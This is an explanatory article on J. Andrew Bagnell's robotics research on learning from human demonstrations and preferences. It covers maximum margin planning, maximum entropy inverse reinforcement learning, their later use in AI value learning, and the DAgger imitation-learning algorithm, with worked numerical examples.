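# J. Andrew Bagnell: learning from human behavior, and its use in AI alignment

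## Learning a robot's costs from demonstrations and preferences, 2001–2011

J. Andrew (Drew) Bagnell is a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University and a co-founder of Aurora, a self-driving vehicle company formed in 2017. Much of his research is about machines that learn how to act from what people do. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, have taken several ideas from it. He finished his doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon in 2004 and joined the faculty that year. According to Aurora, he was at Uber in 2015 and 2016, where he headed perception and autonomy architecture in the self-driving group. He was then Aurora's chief technology officer until July 2020, and is now its chief scientist and a consulting professor at Carnegie Mellon. Students were first authors on the main papers, which cover three methods for learning from human behavior: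 Nathan Ratliff on maximum margin planning, Brian Ziebart on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and Stéphane Ross on DAgger.

Bagnell began in reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and judges each candidate by its reward, a numerical score for how good a state or action is. In *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods*, Bagnell and Schneider (2001) flew a real helicopter with a controller they had found this way. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) credit them with sustained autonomous hover. But reinforcement learning requires someone to specify the reward first. An engineer can do this for a hovering helicopter, but it turned out to be the hardest part of getting a vehicle to cross twenty kilometers of woodland, ditches and scrub.

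### The number nobody could write down

An off-road robot of the 2000s used a perception system to describe each cell of a grid map by its slope, color, vegetation and density of laser returns. A cost function reduced these features to a single number, the cell's cost (a cost is a negative reward), and a planning program found the route across the map with the lowest total cost. The robot drove the first stretch of that route, updated the map with new sensor readings and planned again, so its whole behavior depended on the costs.

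Engineers who set a robot's costs by hand struggled with choices such as how far a vehicle should push through dense bushes to avoid a small ditch. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, faced such choices with Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle built for rough country. They observed that people drive well off-road, but "they are not good at articulating their preferences in doing so." Over three years, version-control logs for Crusher's onboard cost function recorded 145 changes to its structure and more than 300 to its parameters, and the team had to test each one. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, recalls that no other single piece of the navigation code needed as many changes or as much engineering effort.

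But the same engineers could immediately show the robot the right path, by driving it or by drawing a line on an aerial photograph. A recorded example of a person doing the task is called a demonstration, and learning to act from demonstrations is called imitation learning. Its simplest form, behavioral cloning, trains a program to predict the expert's next action from the current situation. Bagnell's group instead wanted to keep the planner, which was good at looking far ahead, and find costs that would make it choose the same path a person had chosen. Inferring a reward or cost function that explains observed behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. An older name, inverse optimal control, goes back to a question that the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked and answered in 1964. Bagnell prefers the older name because reinforcement learning treats the workings of the world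 as unknown, while these methods usually assume that the planner has a model of the world and lacks only the costs.

Learning costs rather than routes had a practical advantage. A rule that turns features into costs applies to any map with the same features, while a route is good for only one start, one goal and one map.

### Maximum margin planning

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) turned this into an optimization problem. A cell's cost is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot has to learn the weights. The cost of a path p is w·f(p), where w is the list of weights and f(p) adds up each feature over the cells on the path.

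One could ask merely that the demonstrated path, d, cost no more than any other. But all-zero weights satisfy that, since every path then costs nothing. The three authors asked for more:

w·f(d) ≤ w·f(p) − L(p), for every path p.

L(p) is the loss, which measures how far the path p departs from the demonstration. The simplest version counts the cells that p visits and the teacher did not. (A smoothed count, which penalized near misses less, worked somewhat better.) A path that strays by one cell must cost at least one unit more than the demonstration, and a path that strays by many cells must cost much more. This required gap is called the margin.

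The method also prefers small weights, because doubling every weight doubles the gap between any two paths, and a margin would be meaningless if the weights could grow freely. Since there may be no set of weights that fits all of a person's paths, the method allows violations of the inequality but penalizes them.

There are far too many possible paths to check one by one, but if the inequality holds for the path with the lowest value of w·f(p) − L(p), it holds for all of them. To find that path, one subtracts the loss from the cost map, cell by cell, and runs an ordinary planner on the result. This is called loss-augmented planning. During training, the subtraction lowers the cost of every cell off the demonstrated path below what it will be in use. If the demonstrated path still has the lowest cost, it will have the lowest cost by a comfortable margin when the loss is no longer subtracted.

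If some other path p* comes out cheapest, the algorithm corrects the weights:

w ← w − α [ f(d) − f(p*) + λw ].

Here α is the step size and λ sets how strongly the method pulls the weights toward zero. The expression in brackets is a subgradient, which takes the place of a slope for functions with kinks. Each step lowers the cost of features that the teacher's path crosses more often than the planner's, and raises the cost of features that the planner's path crosses more often.

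For example, a teacher keeps to a road and crosses 10 road cells. A shortcut to the same goal crosses 2 of those cells and 4 cells of grass, so its loss is 4. With both weights at 1, the demonstration costs 10 and the shortcut costs 6, so the planner takes the shortcut. The feature difference is (10 − 2, 0 − 4), or (8, −4). Without the λ term, a step of 0.1 changes the weights from (1, 1) to (0.2, 1.4). The demonstration then costs 2, and the shortcut costs 0.4 for road plus 5.6 for grass, or 6. The shortcut now costs 4 more than the demonstration, which is the margin its loss requires.

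With a step half as long, the weights would have been (0.6, 1.2) and the two routes would have tied at a cost of 6. An ordinary planner could have chosen either, but the loss-augmented planner would still have chosen the shortcut, which it would have scored at 6 − 4 = 2, and the algorithm would have corrected the weights again. A step longer than 0.125 would have made the cost of road negative. Standard planners such as A*, the search program used in the experiments, cannot handle negative costs, because a robot could keep lowering its total by driving in circles. The algorithm therefore moves any such weight back into the permitted range.

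Much of the method's appeal was that it needed only a fast planner. The same problem can be given to a general-purpose solver for quadratic programs, but for many maps the program is too large to write out. The method also has a proven guarantee for a robot that meets one map after another and sees the right path after each attempt. If some set of weights satisfies every margin, the robot's total loss over n maps grows no faster than about the square root of n, apart from a logarithmic factor, so its average loss per map shrinks toward zero.

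The first experiment used a satellite image that the group reduced to five color classes. A single example path that followed a road taught the planner to follow roads in a part of the image it had not trained on. After training instead on a single path that kept under the trees, over the same terrain as the first, the planner hid among trees in the new area. Nobody had told the program what roads or trees were for, and the two demonstrations differed only in what the person seemed to care about.

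In the second experiment, Ratliff and colleagues used laser scans of an area taken from a helicopter to compare maximum margin planning with two other methods. The first was a behavioral cloning program that predicted which neighboring cell the teacher would enter next. It was right between 70 and 85 percent of the time, but its paths were still poor matches for the teacher's. A route contains many such choices, and a program that makes each one separately can't consider where it leads. The second method learned costs directly from regions that a trainer had labeled as low, medium or high in cost. This trainer knew the planner well, adjusted the labels over several rounds, and had even seen the cost maps that maximum margin planning produced. The resulting map looked right, but the paths the planner drew from it were significantly worse.

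These were small tests, and the researchers admit that they struggled to find good features for the cloning program, so better features might have narrowed that gap. The comparison with the hand-labeled map is more informative. The map's maker had every advantage but was asked to judge the terrain one patch at a time, while the planner needed the right balance between those judgments.

### What the learned costs are not

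Ratliff and colleagues wrote that their method is meant to copy the teacher's output and makes no assumption about whether any real reward function lies behind it. They did not suppose that the program had found out what the teacher really valued.

Plain IRL is ill-posed, meaning that the evidence does not determine a single answer. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because it makes all behavior equally good. Maximum margin planning penalizes that solution, since zero weights give every path the same cost and no path can win by the required margin. Many other solutions remain, however. In the example above, weights of (0.2, 2) satisfy the margin as well as (0.2, 1.4) do, and both choose the road on that map. But suppose the robot can either cross one cell of grass or go around it on eight cells of road. Under the first set of weights, the grass costs 2 and the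 detour 1.6, so the robot goes around. Under the second, the grass costs only 1.4, so it cuts across. The teacher's demonstration doesn't show which choice is right. Maximum margin planning settles it by preferring small weights, a preference that comes from the engineer rather than the teacher.

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had proposed a way around the difficulty in 2004. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then a robot whose behavior collects the same feature totals as the teacher's must earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. One need never find out the true ones. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, raised two objections to this. On real problems there is almost never an optimal policy that matches the teacher's totals, because the teacher is not solving the simplified problem in the robot's computer and is rarely optimal anyway. And once one allows random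 mixtures of policies, infinitely many of them match, some of which behave wildly differently from others. (The maximum entropy model of 2008 answered the second objection by selecting a single distribution over paths.)

Feature matching assumes that the teacher has a reward of a certain form and guarantees that the learner will do as well by that reward, while maximum margin planning assumes only that agreement with the teacher's path is worth having. Bagnell later called the two approaches surprisingly close, since a method that imitates well can also give guarantees about the teacher's reward, if there is one. The distinction hardly matters for keeping a truck on the road. It matters much more for inferring human values from human behavior, about which the 2006 paper makes no guarantees.

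### LEARCH and the Crusher trials

Weighted sums proved too simple for real terrain. In one test with smoothed gray satellite images, the linear method's best weights gave all ground nearly the same cost, so the planner chose roughly the shortest path. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006) had already begun to add new features automatically during training. By 2009 the group had settled on a simpler and faster method, LEARCH ("learning to search").

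LEARCH keeps the loop of planning and correcting but turns the correction into an ordinary learning problem. The program records the features of each cell that only one of the two paths crosses. It labels the cell +1, for "raise the cost", if the path is the planner's, and −1 if it is the teacher's. Any standard regression method, from linear regression to a neural network, can then learn to predict the label from the features. The program adds that prediction to the logarithm of the cost and plans again. Working with logarithms keeps costs positive and means that repeated corrections multiply them, so a cliff's cost can end up thousands of times higher than a track's. On the gray images where the linear method had failed, LEARCH learned the teacher's behavior within six rounds.

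Human demonstrators often steer wider around an obstacle than any cost function could justify when all the ground around it is the same. Their path is longer than necessary, so the basic algorithm keeps lowering the cost of that ground, which spoils what it has learned from better examples. The group addressed this by balancing the corrections that raise costs against those that lower them, and by treating a demonstration as a corridor that contains the best path. Both changes improved the match with paths held back for testing.

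Ratliff and colleagues compared a cost map learned from example paths with one built by engineers, over an area of some 60 square kilometers. On test paths drawn by a colleague who had worked on neither map, the learned map had a lower average loss, 0.551 against 0.675. They also drove Crusher over the same course with each map. With the learned map it drove slightly farther, 6.63 kilometers against 6.49, but over easier ground. The total cost of the drive, as scored by the onboard system from its sensor data, was 11,108 against 14,385, and the highest cost at any one spot was 23.6 against 264.5. A second course gave a similar result. The onboard system used hand-tuned costs, so these scores show that two sources of judgment agreed, but they don't independently measure safety.

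Silver and colleagues then replaced the onboard costs themselves, which had been revised many times, with costs learned from about three kilometers of driving. The demonstrations took a person a few hours, and the group estimates that they replaced easily hundreds of hours of engineering. Crusher had a long-range planner that ignored the limits on how the vehicle could turn and a short-range planner that respected them. The group first learned costs with the long-range planner. When those costs were used to steer the vehicle, the rate at which the safety operator had to stop it doubled, from 0.027 to 0.054 stops per leg of the course. The demonstrations were as good as before, but the program had learned costs that made one planner imitate the driver, and these were too low to keep the vehicle away from obstacles when another planner used them. The group then converted the driver's path into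 maneuvers that the short-range planner could perform and learned the costs with that planner. The rate was then 0.030, statistically no different from that of the engineered system, and the vehicle drove a little faster and backed up less.

### Comparisons instead of demonstrations: LittleDog

The same problem arose with LittleDog, a small four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. To cross rocks, it had to decide where to put each foot, and somebody had to specify what makes a foothold good. At first the group used demonstrations here too. An operator steered the robot over rough terrain, and LEARCH learned a cost for footsteps from the shape of the ground and the resulting stance, choosing each time among 961 possible positions for the next foot. The learned costs favored stable cracks in the rock, as the operator had.

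For the final system, the team gave its expert an easier task: comparing two samples of terrain and saying which was better. *Optimization And Learning For Rough Terrain Legged Locomotion* (Zucker, Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues, 2011) describes how a ranking method used these preference comparisons to learn a utility, a score for terrain. The preferred sample in each pair had to score higher than the other by a margin. This is a simpler form of the inequality used in maximum margin planning in 2006, which compared a demonstrated path with every alternative instead of just one. The team reports that learning costs by a simple method of inverse optimal control spared it much of the careful engineering it would otherwise have needed.

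To give a demonstration, a person has to do the task well, which is awkward when the task is coordinating a robot's four legs. Comparing two options only requires recognizing the better one, but each answer carries little information. Crusher's three kilometers of driving implied hundreds of thousands of examples of ground to cross and millions of ground to avoid, whereas a single comparison only ranks two patches of ground. On LittleDog, the utility only had to score terrain, and the planner worked out the sequence of steps. The robot crossed a variety of rough ground with these costs, though constant replanning, reflexes and feedback control also contributed. Learning a score from a person's choices between pairs is also the first stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers later used to train language models.

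## Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and value learning, from 2008

Maximum margin planning works best when one set of costs makes the demonstrated path clearly better than every alternative, which is seldom true of ordinary behavior. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) asked 21 students to choose among seven routes for a trip they knew well. No route was the favorite of more than eight students under any one set of conditions, and 15 of the 21 changed their choice with conditions such as snow or rush hour. Some of this variation comes from factors missing from a map and some is error, but either way, no single set of costs makes all the choices optimal.

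In the same year, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) assigned a probability to every path instead of assuming one right path. Bagnell and Anind Dey were co-authors of both papers. The method kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the expert's feature totals on average. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, the model's expected totals for the same trips should be the same. But a model could meet that requirement with absurd routes that avoid interstates and bridges on every trip except one, then go in circles on that one. The group needed a principled way to choose among all the mixtures of paths that give the right totals.

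### The least committed distribution

They chose the distribution with the highest entropy. Entropy, H = −Σ P(p) log P(p), measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the paths p. It is zero when one path is certain and highest when all paths are equally likely. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had argued in 1957 that when several distributions fit the evidence, one should choose the one with the highest entropy, because choosing any other means assuming something the evidence does not support.

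The problem is then to maximize H subject to

Σ P(p) f(p) = f̃,

where f(p) lists the feature totals of path p and f̃ is their average over the demonstrations. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each feature's constraint. Call the list of these multipliers θ, and let μ be the multiplier for the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(p) to zero gives

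−log P(p) − 1 + θ·f(p) + μ = 0,

and therefore

P(p) = exp(θ·f(p)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(θ·f(p)) over all paths. The multipliers turn out to be reward weights, and θ·f(p) is the reward of the path. So if actions have predictable results, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely.

Suppose three routes have costs of 1, 2 and 3, which are rewards of −1, −2 and −3. The exponentials of the rewards are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, which sum to 0.553. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each extra unit of cost makes a route about 2.7 times less likely. Doubling all three costs would keep the routes in the same order but raise the probability of the best one to 0.87, so the scale of the costs reflects how consistently the person chooses low-cost routes.

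To learn the weights, the program looks for those that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient, the direction in which to change θ, is

f̃ − Σ P(p) f(p),

the demonstrated feature totals minus those the model expects. Maximum margin planning makes almost the same correction, but it compares the teacher's path with one competing path from the planner, where the maximum entropy model uses an average over all paths. With predictable dynamics the problem is convex, so following the gradient cannot lead to a false optimum.

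Suppose the routes in the example are 1, 2 and 3 miles long, and the cost is 1 per mile. The average distance under the model is then 1.42 miles. If a driver takes the short route six times in ten, the middle one three times and the long one once, the demonstrated average is 1.5 miles. The program therefore lowers the cost per mile to about 0.83, which gives the routes probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116 and makes the averages agree. The model would learn the same cost from a driver who took the short route three times in four and the long one otherwise, because that driver also averages 1.5 miles and the model reproduces only the totals of its features.

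A city has far too many routes to list, so the program computes the expected totals in two sweeps. The backward sweep starts at the destination, which gets a value of 1. For every other road segment, the program multiplies the exponential of each exit's reward by the value of the segment that exit leads to, then adds up the results. This sum is the total weight of all paths from that segment to the destination, and each exit's share of it is the probability that the driver takes that exit. The forward sweep starts with a probability of 1 at the origin and divides it among the exits according to these shares, which gives the expected number of visits to each segment. Multiplying each segment's expected visits by its features and adding up the results gives the expected totals.

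Other researchers had already applied an exponential rule to single actions, so that a driver at each junction favors the exit with the better onward route. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and the first junction offers either route 3 or a road that later divides into routes 1 and 2. Choosing junction by junction gives route 3 a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, while the maximum entropy model gives each route a third. The junction rule gives higher probability to routes with fewer branches, so the best path may not be the most probable. But if routes 1 and 2 differ only by one side street, the maximum entropy model still gives the pair twice the probability of route 3, although most people would call them the same route.

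### Twenty-five taxi drivers

The group tested the model on GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving in about three months. They matched the GPS traces to a map of more than 300,000 road segments, divided the traces into about 13,000 trips, and discarded about 30 percent of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular. The features described the type of road, its speed, its number of lanes and the turns between segments.

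For the first test, Ziebart and colleagues trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and destination. The maximum entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the driver's. The best version of the junction-by-junction model reached 77.7 percent, maximum margin planning 75.3 percent, and a planner that chose the fastest route 72.4 percent. The maximum entropy prediction matched at least 90 percent of the route on 53 percent of trips, against 47 percent for maximum margin planning. Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements were statistically significant, but the lead over the junction-by-junction model was only about one percentage point in distance. Maximum margin planning also could not give the probability of a route, which other uses of the maximum entropy model required.

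In the companion study, Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate adjustment for each road segment, and trained the model on 80 percent of the trips. The share of route distance the model matched rose to 82.6 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for the fastest route and 62.5 percent for the best model based on how often drivers had made each turn before. Given the destination, the model also predicted 93.2 percent of turns correctly, compared with 86.2 percent for the best turn-frequency model. The turn-frequency models needed examples of each junction, while the learned costs carried over to roads the drivers had hardly used.

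The group also used the route probabilities, with Bayes's theorem, to guess where a driver was going. A destination becomes less likely if the route so far would be a poor way to reach it. The learned preferences helped most early in the trip, when the driver had revealed little. After a tenth of the trip, the model's average error was 6.7 kilometers, compared with 7.7 for Predestination, an existing system that assumes people drive efficiently toward their goals. Predestination was slightly better after 60 percent of the trip and slightly worse after 90 percent.

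### When the world is random

Many actions, unlike turns on a road map, have uncertain results. The 2008 paper handled these with an approximation that multiplies the exponential of a path's reward by the probability of the events along it. This can treat a person as if they could count on good luck. Suppose a driver can take a road with a reward of −2, or a tunnel that is clear half the time, with a reward of 0, and jammed half the time, with a reward of −10. The approximation gives the road a weight of exp(−2), or 0.135, and the tunnel a weight of about 0.5, nearly all of it from the case where the tunnel is clear. It predicts that the driver takes the tunnel 79 percent of the time, although the tunnel's average reward is −5, which is worse than the road's.

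Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by measuring the uncertainty of each action given only what the person could have known at the time. The resulting rule works backward from the end. With r for reward, s for the situation and a for the action,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V(s′) over the possible next situations s′,

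V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions,

and the probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The average over outcomes now comes before the exponential. The tunnel therefore counts as a cost of 5, and the driver takes it about 5 percent of the time. Replacing the "log of a sum of exponentials" with an ordinary maximum turns the rule into standard optimal planning. When outcomes are certain, it gives the same probabilities as the 2008 model.

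The three authors also proved that this predictor has the smallest worst-case error among all predictors given only these feature averages and the world's dynamics. Error here is measured by the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. In a helicopter simulator, they generated five deliberately imperfect attempts at hovering and learned costs from them. Maximum margin planning did badly because no costs made such flying optimal. A controller that used the causal model's costs did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost, and often better.

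The procedure published in 2008 had a further problem. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that its two sweeps only approximate the expected totals that the model defines, which Ziebart confirmed to them. Their counterexample is a world where every action leads to every situation with equal probability. There the published procedure expects equal visits everywhere, whatever the rewards, while the model's own formula favors rewarding places. (Equal visits are in fact what would happen, since no choice has any effect. The exact calculation is faithful to the original model, including its habit of crediting people with luck.)

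The difference mattered in practice. On a small grid of slippery ice, their exact algorithm reduced the error of the learned reward more than tenfold. On taxi trips from Porto in Portugal, the 2008 procedure predicted routes less accurately than assuming that drivers take the shortest path. The Porto and Pittsburgh studies are hard to compare because the Porto test used no turn features and the Pittsburgh group considered only reasonably good routes. The Pittsburgh scores are still valid measures of prediction because they came from trips withheld from training, but they are weaker evidence about whether the learned costs were right.

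### What alignment research took

Value learning is the approach to AI alignment in which a system learns what people want from evidence such as their behavior, instead of being given a fixed goal. The idea of using IRL for this came mainly from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper and Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper. The 2008 paper's contribution to value learning was a model of people as noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose well but make random mistakes, with bad mistakes rarer than small ones. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir had used a similar model for single actions in 2007.

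In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) take their definition of IRL from Ng and Russell and their account of learning from a teacher from Abbeel and Ng. They describe the person in the 2008 model as "noisily expert". They add a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee should learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

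In this game, the best demonstration is often not the best way to do the task. In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that expects the human to act this way would conclude that the human strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the human gives up 0.02, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. An IRL program that assumes people always act for the immediate reward will misinterpret the actions of a person who is trying to teach it.

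In their experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot learn with the 2008 algorithm. On a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards, it did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones that maximized reward. They also varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be. An intermediate setting worked best, because a robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from watching, while many rewards share a best path and can't be distinguished if the robot expects perfection.

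Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied the same reasoning to rewards that engineers write down. They treat a written reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted in the situations the engineer had in mind. In their model, the probability that an engineer writes a given reward grows exponentially with how well it works in those situations, by the engineer's true standard. They use the 2008 path distribution to model how the robot will behave. One of their two ways of computing what the engineer wanted also uses the 2008 normalizing constant Z. It amounts to having the robot follow the written reward in the training world, then run maximum entropy IRL on its own behavior as if a person had demonstrated it.

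They tested this in a grid world where the engineer rewards reaching a target and prefers dirt to grass, but forgets that lava exists. Since the training map has no lava, rewards that penalize lava fit the evidence as well as rewards that ignore it. The robot plans for the worst of these rewards, so it goes around the lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through it. However, the cautious robot would avoid anything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold. It also did much worse when the engineer's reward depended on a classifier that sorted the terrain into known types. The classifier's output is not a weighted sum of the raw sensor readings, which made it harder to find rewards that matched the intended behavior and to tell how uncertain those rewards were.

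In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues used the causal version to learn a person's preferences from how they have left their surroundings. If someone has been walking around a room with a vase in the middle and the vase is intact, they probably took care not to break it. The algorithm infers which rewards would have led a noisily rational person to leave the room in that state.

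### Goals and mistakes

All of these methods need an assumption about how goals produce behavior. Suppose a driver takes a long way around every day because she wrongly believes a bridge is closed. A model with a feature for bridges and none for beliefs will infer that she dislikes bridges. More data will strengthen this inference, because the noisy-rationality model treats mistakes as random, and she makes the same one every day. A helpful system should plan around bridges for a driver who dislikes them, but it should tell this driver that the bridge is open.

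Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalized the difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behavior and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior. Without assumptions about the planner, the observer therefore can't rule out any reward function. In the bridge example, one could tell the driver that the bridge is open and see what she does, but this helps only if one assumes that she acts on her beliefs, which is an assumption about the planner. The result holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

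Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a person's goals can't be inferred by preferring the simplest explanation of their behavior, which is how scientists usually choose among explanations that fit equally well. One very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and just follows a fixed rule. Another is that the person perfectly maximizes a reward for doing whatever they in fact do. Any sensible account of someone's goals and biases also has an opposite, which reverses both the goals and the way the person acts on them. It predicts the same behavior and is hardly any longer to write down. This is the most damaging problem, since a system that chose the opposite account would work against the person on everything. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with examples from psychology.

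Any practical system will make assumptions about people, so it matters how wrong those assumptions can be before its answers become unreliable. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied this mathematically in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and a sequel the next year. They examined the three usual models of the human: perfect optimality, noisy rationality for single actions, and maximum causal entropy. The noisy-rationality model can be wrong about how noisy a person is and still recover the right ordering of policies. But none of the three models is robust to mistakes about how much the person discounts future rewards, or to mistakes about how the world responds to actions, such as the driver's false belief about the bridge. Even a small mistake of either kind can produce a large error in the inferred reward.

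One reply is to model the biases that psychologists have already found. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this for short-sighted planning and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, inferring a person's preferences and biases together. This works for the biases included in the model, but a bias left out of it will still look like a preference.

Another is to combine several kinds of evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list demonstrations, answers to comparison questions, written rewards and the control signals of someone steering a robot. For the last of these, they cite a paper that Bagnell co-wrote. The driver could say that she thinks the bridge is closed. Comparing different kinds of evidence can reveal errors in each, but each kind needs its own account of how people produce it. If every account assumes noisy rationality, they may all be wrong in the same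 way.

Bagnell's group had a more modest aim from the start. In the workshop abstract *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey promise nearly the expert's reward "even when that exact reward function is unrecoverable". Feature matching guarantees this for any reward that is a weighted sum of the measured features. That is enough for predicting where taxis will go, and the argument about goals and mistakes does not affect it. But a system that matches the driver's feature totals will send her the long way around every day, just as she would have gone. Value learning is supposed to help people get what they want in cases where they would fail by themselves, so it has to distinguish the goal from the mistake.

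People infer what others want from their behavior all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that humans share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or an understandable error. A system cannot learn these assumptions from behavior alone, so someone has to build them in. Their paper sketches one way to begin, but no method has yet supplied a set that covers human values in general.

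*Insights from the Inverse* (2025), by Jared Joselowitz, Ritam Majumdar and colleagues, applies IRL to language models. They took models trained to be less toxic and tried to recover the training reward from the text the models produced. Their best recovered reward predicted human preferences with up to 85 percent accuracy, but they also found that more than one reward could explain the models' behavior. Researchers can compare a reward recovered from a language model with the one used in training, but they have no such record for a person.

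## DAgger and the problem of compounding errors, from 2010

In the map experiments of 2006, a behavioral cloning program usually predicted the teacher's next move correctly but still drew poor routes. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) identified a general reason why cloning can do well in training and fail in use. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the examples a program handles in use resemble its training examples. This works for a spam filter, because how it classifies one message doesn't change the next. But a driver's steering changes what the driver sees next. If a cloned policy drifts toward the edge of the road, it gets views that rarely occur in a good driver's recordings, so it is more likely to make another mistake and move even further from its training data. Roboticists call this compounding error. The difference between the situations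 in training and those in use is what statisticians call covariate shift.

### How one percent can become a hundred

Let e be the share of steps on which a cloned policy disagrees with the expert, measured on the expert's own runs, and let T be the number of steps in a run. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the policy's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²e. With e = 0.01 and T = 100, this bound is 100, which is the loss from failing at every step. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be Te, or 1.

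An error rate of 1 percent over 100 steps amounts to one mistake per run, but the rate doesn't show at which step the mistake happens. Suppose it always happens on the first step and puts the car in a ditch for good. The policy is right about the other 99 steps in the expert's recordings, so it scores 99 percent on held-out demonstrations, but when it drives the car, it spends every run in the ditch. If the mistakes are instead spread evenly, with a 1 percent chance of an unrecoverable one at each step, the car spends about 37 of the 100 steps in the ditch on average.

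### The DAgger loop

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects the missing examples by letting the learner make its mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe it as a loop:

1. The expert does the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy does the task.
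3. The expert labels each situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the program keeps the policy that does best in validation.

DAgger produces a single policy, unlike the two remedies offered in the earlier paper. One of these trained a separate policy for every time step, which is impractical for long tasks. The other, SMILe, produced a random mixture of policies, some worse than others, so its behavior could be unstable.

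DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, the study of programs that must make a choice in each round before they receive its score. A program has "no regret" if its average score over many rounds approaches that of the best single choice it could have made in every round. For suitable scoring rules, a program has no regret if it always picks whatever would have done best in the earlier rounds, which is what DAgger does when it retrains on all its data.

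Here each choice is a policy, scored by how often it disagrees with the expert in the situations it reaches. Suppose some policy could fit all the collected labels with an error of 1 percent. No regret then means that the policies' errors, each measured in that policy's own situations, average close to 1 percent. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so it errs at most about 1 percent of the time in the situations it reaches. Cloning doesn't guarantee this, because its 1 percent error is measured in the expert's situations.

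The extra cost is then at most about uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a kart can steer back onto its line within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows linearly with T. If a single mistake sends it over a cliff, u is close to T and the bound is quadratic again. The guarantee also requires an expert who can label any situation the learner reaches, and a class of policies that can fit the labels, since otherwise e is large. The number of rounds required grows roughly in proportion to uT.

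### Two games, handwriting and a forest

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person demonstrated the steering, and the program learned to steer from a shrunken image of the screen. Cloning did not improve as the person recorded more laps, because the laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With SMILe's policy, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds of training. With DAgger's, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

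In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no examples of standing against one and often stayed stuck there. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the planner labeled those situations with the action it would take, and later policies learned to jump free. The final policies traveled about 2,980 units per stage, on stages averaging 4,200 to 4,300 units. Letting the expert choose some of the actions in early rounds raised the distance to 3,030, possibly because the data held fewer near-identical examples of Mario stuck in one spot.

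The last test was reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A program that read each letter separately got 82 percent of the letters right. A program that also used the previous letter, and was always given the correct one in training, got 83.6 percent. When DAgger trained the program using its own guesses of the previous letter instead, it got 85.5 percent, about the same as an older method called SEARN. The gain is small, but a wrong guess in this task changes only a small part of the next input.

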